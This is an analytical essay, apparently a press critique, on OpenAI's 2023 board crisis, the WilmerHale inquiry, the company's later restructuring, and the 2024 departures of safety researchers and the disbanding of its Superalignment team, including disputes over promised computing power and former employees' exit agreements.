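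Toner and Murati each have a reputation to protect, but their accounts mostly agree. The board needed Murati to vouch for its decision, and she would not because the board had failed to prepare for it. No one can know whether her public support could have kept the staff together. Her fear that OpenAI would collapse was reasonable, since Nadella had offered to hire everyone.

### Should the investors have had a say?

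On 29 November, Metz (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that OpenAI "has been criticized" for a structure that let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting the company's largest investors. She did not name any critics, though there were several. According to The Information, the hedge fund Third Point, which counted Microsoft among its largest holdings, had accused the board of "stunningly poor governance". The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told friends it was ridiculous that major shareholders had no say.

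Their complaint has some merit. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft got only a few minutes' notice. Its executives could have told the directors how staff, customers and other investors were likely to react. The directors had no shares to lose if they were wrong, and no shareholder could vote them out. Even someone who thinks investors should not control such a company could think that a competent board would have asked them a few questions first.

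The founders, however, meant to keep investors out of such decisions. A board that needs investors' permission to dismiss a profitable chief executive cannot reliably put its mission ahead of profit. Altman and his co-founders "purposely created" this arrangement, the Journal wrote, and Altman often pointed out that the board could fire him. Metz's sentence gives only the criticism, so readers would mistake a deliberate safeguard for a design flaw. Bloomberg's 22 November story had explained that the founders set up the nonprofit so that financial gain would not dictate its work.

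Consulting investors would also have been risky. Platformer reported that the directors moved quickly because they expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them if he found out. If they had told Microsoft in advance, he might well have found out. But by acting quickly and in secret, the directors also gave themselves no time to prepare the staff or recruit a permanent successor. Better planning would have helped them more than consulting Microsoft.

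In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's unusual structure would work, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to regulate AI companies. They defended the board's independence as an aim while admitting that it had failed as a safeguard, and the events of November 2023 support that admission. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but Microsoft's job offers and the staff's threat to leave prevented them from making the decision last. A few days after the essay, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) still called Toner one of the "ringleaders" of a "coup", even though the bylaws gave the directors the power they used.

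The blogger Jason Kottke wrote of the outcome that "the money won", and quoted Charlie Warzel's article *The Money Always Wins*. Platformer, however, noted that the old board had gained concessions by holding out. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed, the departing directors had input on new members, and Altman and Brockman lost their board seats. The board also secured an independent investigation.

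### The inquiry, and Bloomberg's paid contributor

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in full. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as the cause. It found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but too hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

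That last phrase is weaker than the exoneration many people took it for, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. The firm also found that the board's original statement had accurately described its reasons. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors from outside the company were added.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the inquiry. OpenAI released its own summary, not the report. The committee answered to a board that existed only because of the deal to reinstate Altman. One person the law firm interviewed told The Washington Post that it offered no way to share information confidentially, which would discourage employees from criticising a chief executive who was back in charge. Some of the findings favoured the old directors, so Mowshowitz went too far in thinking the investigation "probably was not real". But without the full report, outsiders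 can't check how thoroughly the law firm investigated.

Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the inquiry with Taylor and was also a paid contributor to Bloomberg's television channel. Bloomberg disclosed this on 22 November 2023, both in its main story on Altman's return and in a profile, *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023). Fortune's copy of Metz's story a week later lists him as a director and former Treasury secretary but leaves out the Bloomberg job. The original may have included it, since Fortune sometimes changes the text. If Metz did leave it out, that was a small lapse, since the story is brief and mentions him once.

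Bloomberg's payments to Summers are a bigger problem than one missing disclosure. On 1 December, two days into his job as an OpenAI director, he said on Bloomberg Television that the company must be a "corporation with a conscience". Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023) again disclosed that the channel paid him. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest, but Bloomberg was still paying a director of a company that its reporters covered almost daily. There is no evidence that this softened their work. A week after the interview, Bloomberg published its detailed account of the old directors' complaints about Altman.

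The arrangement ended two years later, when Summers withdrew from public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, reported his resignation and also told readers about his paid Bloomberg television role, which a Bloomberg spokesperson confirmed was ending too. She wrote that Summers had "conducted an internal review" of the firing, which is imprecise, because WilmerHale investigated and briefed his committee.

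### OpenAI's structure since 2023

Fortune (2024) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing to free its commercial arm from the nonprofit board's control. The company dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, it completed a restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove those directors. The foundation owned about 26% of the business at the time, and Microsoft owned about 27%.

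On paper, the nonprofit still has the final say, but the investors are now ordinary shareholders, and the company's directors have a duty to consider their interests. By May 2026 the business was worth $852 billion and heading for a stock market listing, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. A board that wanted to dismiss Altman today would face investors with far more money at stake than the four directors did in 2023. Murati told Chang that governance "should not hinge on one person", and that even well-intentioned leaders need checks and balances because they make mistakes.

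## The 2024 safety departures and the end of the Superalignment team

On 14 May 2024, six months after voting to fire Altman, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, tied his exit to the firing and recalled that he had soon regretted his part in it. She relied on public statements because OpenAI did not immediately reply to her. Jakub Pachocki, the research director, would become chief scientist. He is the Jakub mentioned in Sutskever's memo, which was still secret at the time.

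Fortune's copy of the story mentions neither Leike nor the Superalignment team. Leike's absence is understandable, because Fortune published the copy at 7.46pm New York time and he did not post "I resigned" until later that night. Omitting the team is harder to excuse, since Sutskever had jointly led it and his exit put its future in doubt.

Metz also quoted Sutskever's remark that OpenAI's progress had been "nothing short of miraculous", but not the rest of his sentence, in which he said he was confident that the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Fortune's editors may have cut it. The story also makes a small error in crediting Sutskever with a blog post saying that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Altman wrote those words in a message to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November 2023.

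Leike had also left by the next morning, and Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, raised the possibility that the company's safety staff were being "hollowed out". He listed three earlier departures: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April after losing confidence in the company, William Saunders had left earlier in the year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Like Metz, Hetzner relied mostly on public posts, but he presented the departures together as a possible pattern. Aschenbrenner's case weakens that pattern because he did not resign over safety.

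Hetzner did print Sutskever's whole sentence, and thought it suggested that he was not leaving because of safety concerns. But the sentence is poor evidence of what Sutskever thought, because his farewell post endorsed Altman's leadership by name, which is hard to square with his memo and later testimony.

### Did OpenAI "dissolve" the team?

On 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the Superalignment team. Metz's role in the report is still unknown. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) shows only the opening, without a byline, and Daily Maverick's fuller copy, *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), credits only "Bloomberg".

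It is also unclear which outlet had the news first. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024), credits Bloomberg, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credits Wired and other outlets. CNBC's report relied on one anonymous person, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI is Dissolving Team Focused on Long-Term AI Risks* (2024). Bloomberg was better sourced because it had a statement from OpenAI.

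Bloomberg paraphrased OpenAI as saying that it would no longer keep the Superalignment team as "a standalone entity" and was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". The reporters themselves chose the word "dissolved", and the headlines on both copies omit the qualifier "effectively".

The word was fair as a description of what happened to the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. (He dated Leike's resignation to that Friday, but Leike had announced it on Tuesday night and only explained it on Friday.)

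Some of the research continued, as Bloomberg reported. Its story named John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, as the new scientific lead for alignment, and mentioned a separate preparedness team that studied catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo, who had no reason to flatter the company, later said that some former members were doing similar work on other teams. But Schulman left for Anthropic in August, within three months of taking the role. OpenAI has since closed other safety teams, including Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and later the preparedness team, according to a Financial Times report that CTech cited.

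Bloomberg's headline places the dissolution "after" Sutskever's exit, which suggests that his exit led to it. But OpenAI said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is right, the reorganisation started before the resignations and may have contributed to Leike's. Leike may also have left because of Sutskever's exit, which a person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg was "the last straw" after Leike's own disagreements with the company.

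The reporters also wrote, without giving a source, that Sutskever had "clashed" with Altman over how fast to develop AI. Bloomberg had dropped this explanation from its December account of the firing, and bringing it back made the end of the safety team look like a continuation of the same dispute.

### Leike's complaint and the promised computing power

Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with the leadership about its priorities, until they reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning access to the specialised chips that AI research needs. This was the most useful part of his criticism because reporters could check it, unlike a complaint about culture.

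Altman first replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer answer signed "Sam and Greg". According to Axios, he claimed the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Kahn noted that the two men wanted to put much more effort into testing models under development than into theories about controlling later ones. This position is reasonable, but it is close to the priorities Leike objected to. In the passages Axios and Kahn quoted, Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike on computing power.

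When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Bloomberg's 17 May story included the promise and Leike's complaint, but did not address whether OpenAI had kept the promise. Four days later Kahn reported that it had not. Half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work all told him it never received anything close to 20%. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. They said Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

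Kahn's sources were close to a disappointed team and may have exaggerated how badly management treated it, but he had more of them than Bloomberg had cited for most of its claims about the firing, and he reported where they disagreed. Five said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, while one said it had existed from the start. The team may have suffered after the crisis because of Sutskever's part in the firing, or because he had lost influence. But if the shortage existed from the start, OpenAI was already neglecting its promise when Sutskever was chief scientist and a director.

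The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. At an even pace, the team should have received about 4% in its ten months. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the team got less than half of what an even pace would have given it. OpenAI could have argued that most of the 20% was still to come, but it disbanded the team within a year.

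Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said the team had to hold back on more ambitious ideas.

### What former employees were free to say

On 17 May Vox published two stories about the people leaving. Samuel's *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded* drew on company insiders to explain the exits. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Toner, who had seen the company as a board member, had the same complaint.

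The other story, Piper's (2024) *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, helped explain why so few former employees had spoken up. OpenAI's exit agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was "likely worth millions of dollars", in a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog.

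Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said the company was changing its paperwork. The agreements came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* dates them to 2019 at the latest, so OpenAI did not invent them to silence people after the board crisis.

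The agreements affect how far to trust everyone's account of the departures. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. That is more informative than Bloomberg's explanation that its source was discussing private conversations. Praise from a departing employee means little when criticism could cost them so much money. Kokotajlo's criticism deserves some extra weight because he had been prepared to lose his equity to be free to make it.

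### How many left, and why

In August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term safety of AGI remained. She named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. In the reply she printed, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but did not dispute the figures.

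The estimate still came from one man, Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and it depends on whom he counted. It is also harder to interpret without knowing how many other OpenAI researchers left in the same months. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout, though he could not speak for all of them. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. Goldman also cited prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought such fears were overblown. If they are right, the loss of these people may have mattered less, but that would not change why they left.

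The law professor Peter Salib drew a much firmer conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), an essay for Lawfare. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI risk, because it had the best models to study and plenty of money, and an employee there could raise the alarm if something dangerous appeared. He concluded that such people would leave only if the company had clearly given up on supporting safety work.

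Salib considered whether the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were "trying desperately to stay relevant". He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He accepted that people inside OpenAI might honestly disagree about the danger, but still thought it irresponsible to disband the team after ten months.

Salib's argument, published on 22 May, is weakest where it assumes that Leike and Sutskever had nowhere better to go. Six days later Bloomberg reported that Leike was joining Anthropic, in a story that *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) credits to Metz alone in its bibliography. Leike still works at Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence that June and is now its chief executive. Both men could continue their research elsewhere, so they could have left because they expected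 to do better work there, even if they didn't believe that OpenAI had abandoned safety. But a rival's offer doesn't explain why Leike wanted to leave, and he had publicly given his reasons before the news of his new job.

Sutskever fits Salib's argument less well. According to Kahn's sources, he never went back to work after Altman's return and played no part in running the team. His resignation in May formalized a break that had happened in November, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety policy in 2024. His absence may still have damaged the team, since the sources said nobody else on it had enough influence to secure computing power.

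There were also reasonable arguments for the reorganisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, according to Axios, though critics argued that a dedicated team is the best way to protect resources for safety work. But the Superalignment team could not get the chips even as a dedicated team, so separation alone was not enough protection.

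In late May OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards before making recommendations to the board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented it as a replacement for the Superalignment team, which he mistakenly called a safety committee. The new committee was set up to advise on decisions, so it could not take over the team's research. The directors on it were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* also lists several senior staff, including Schulman and Pachocki. Altman was an awkward choice because the directors who fired him had accused him of misinforming them about safety reviews.

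None of these explanations accounts for OpenAI's management refusing requests for computing power while the team still existed. Those refusals are better evidence of neglect than the resignations, because they were management's decisions and interpreting them doesn't require guessing why anyone left. But they concern research on controlling future AI systems, so they don't show that OpenAI was equally careless about the products it was already selling.
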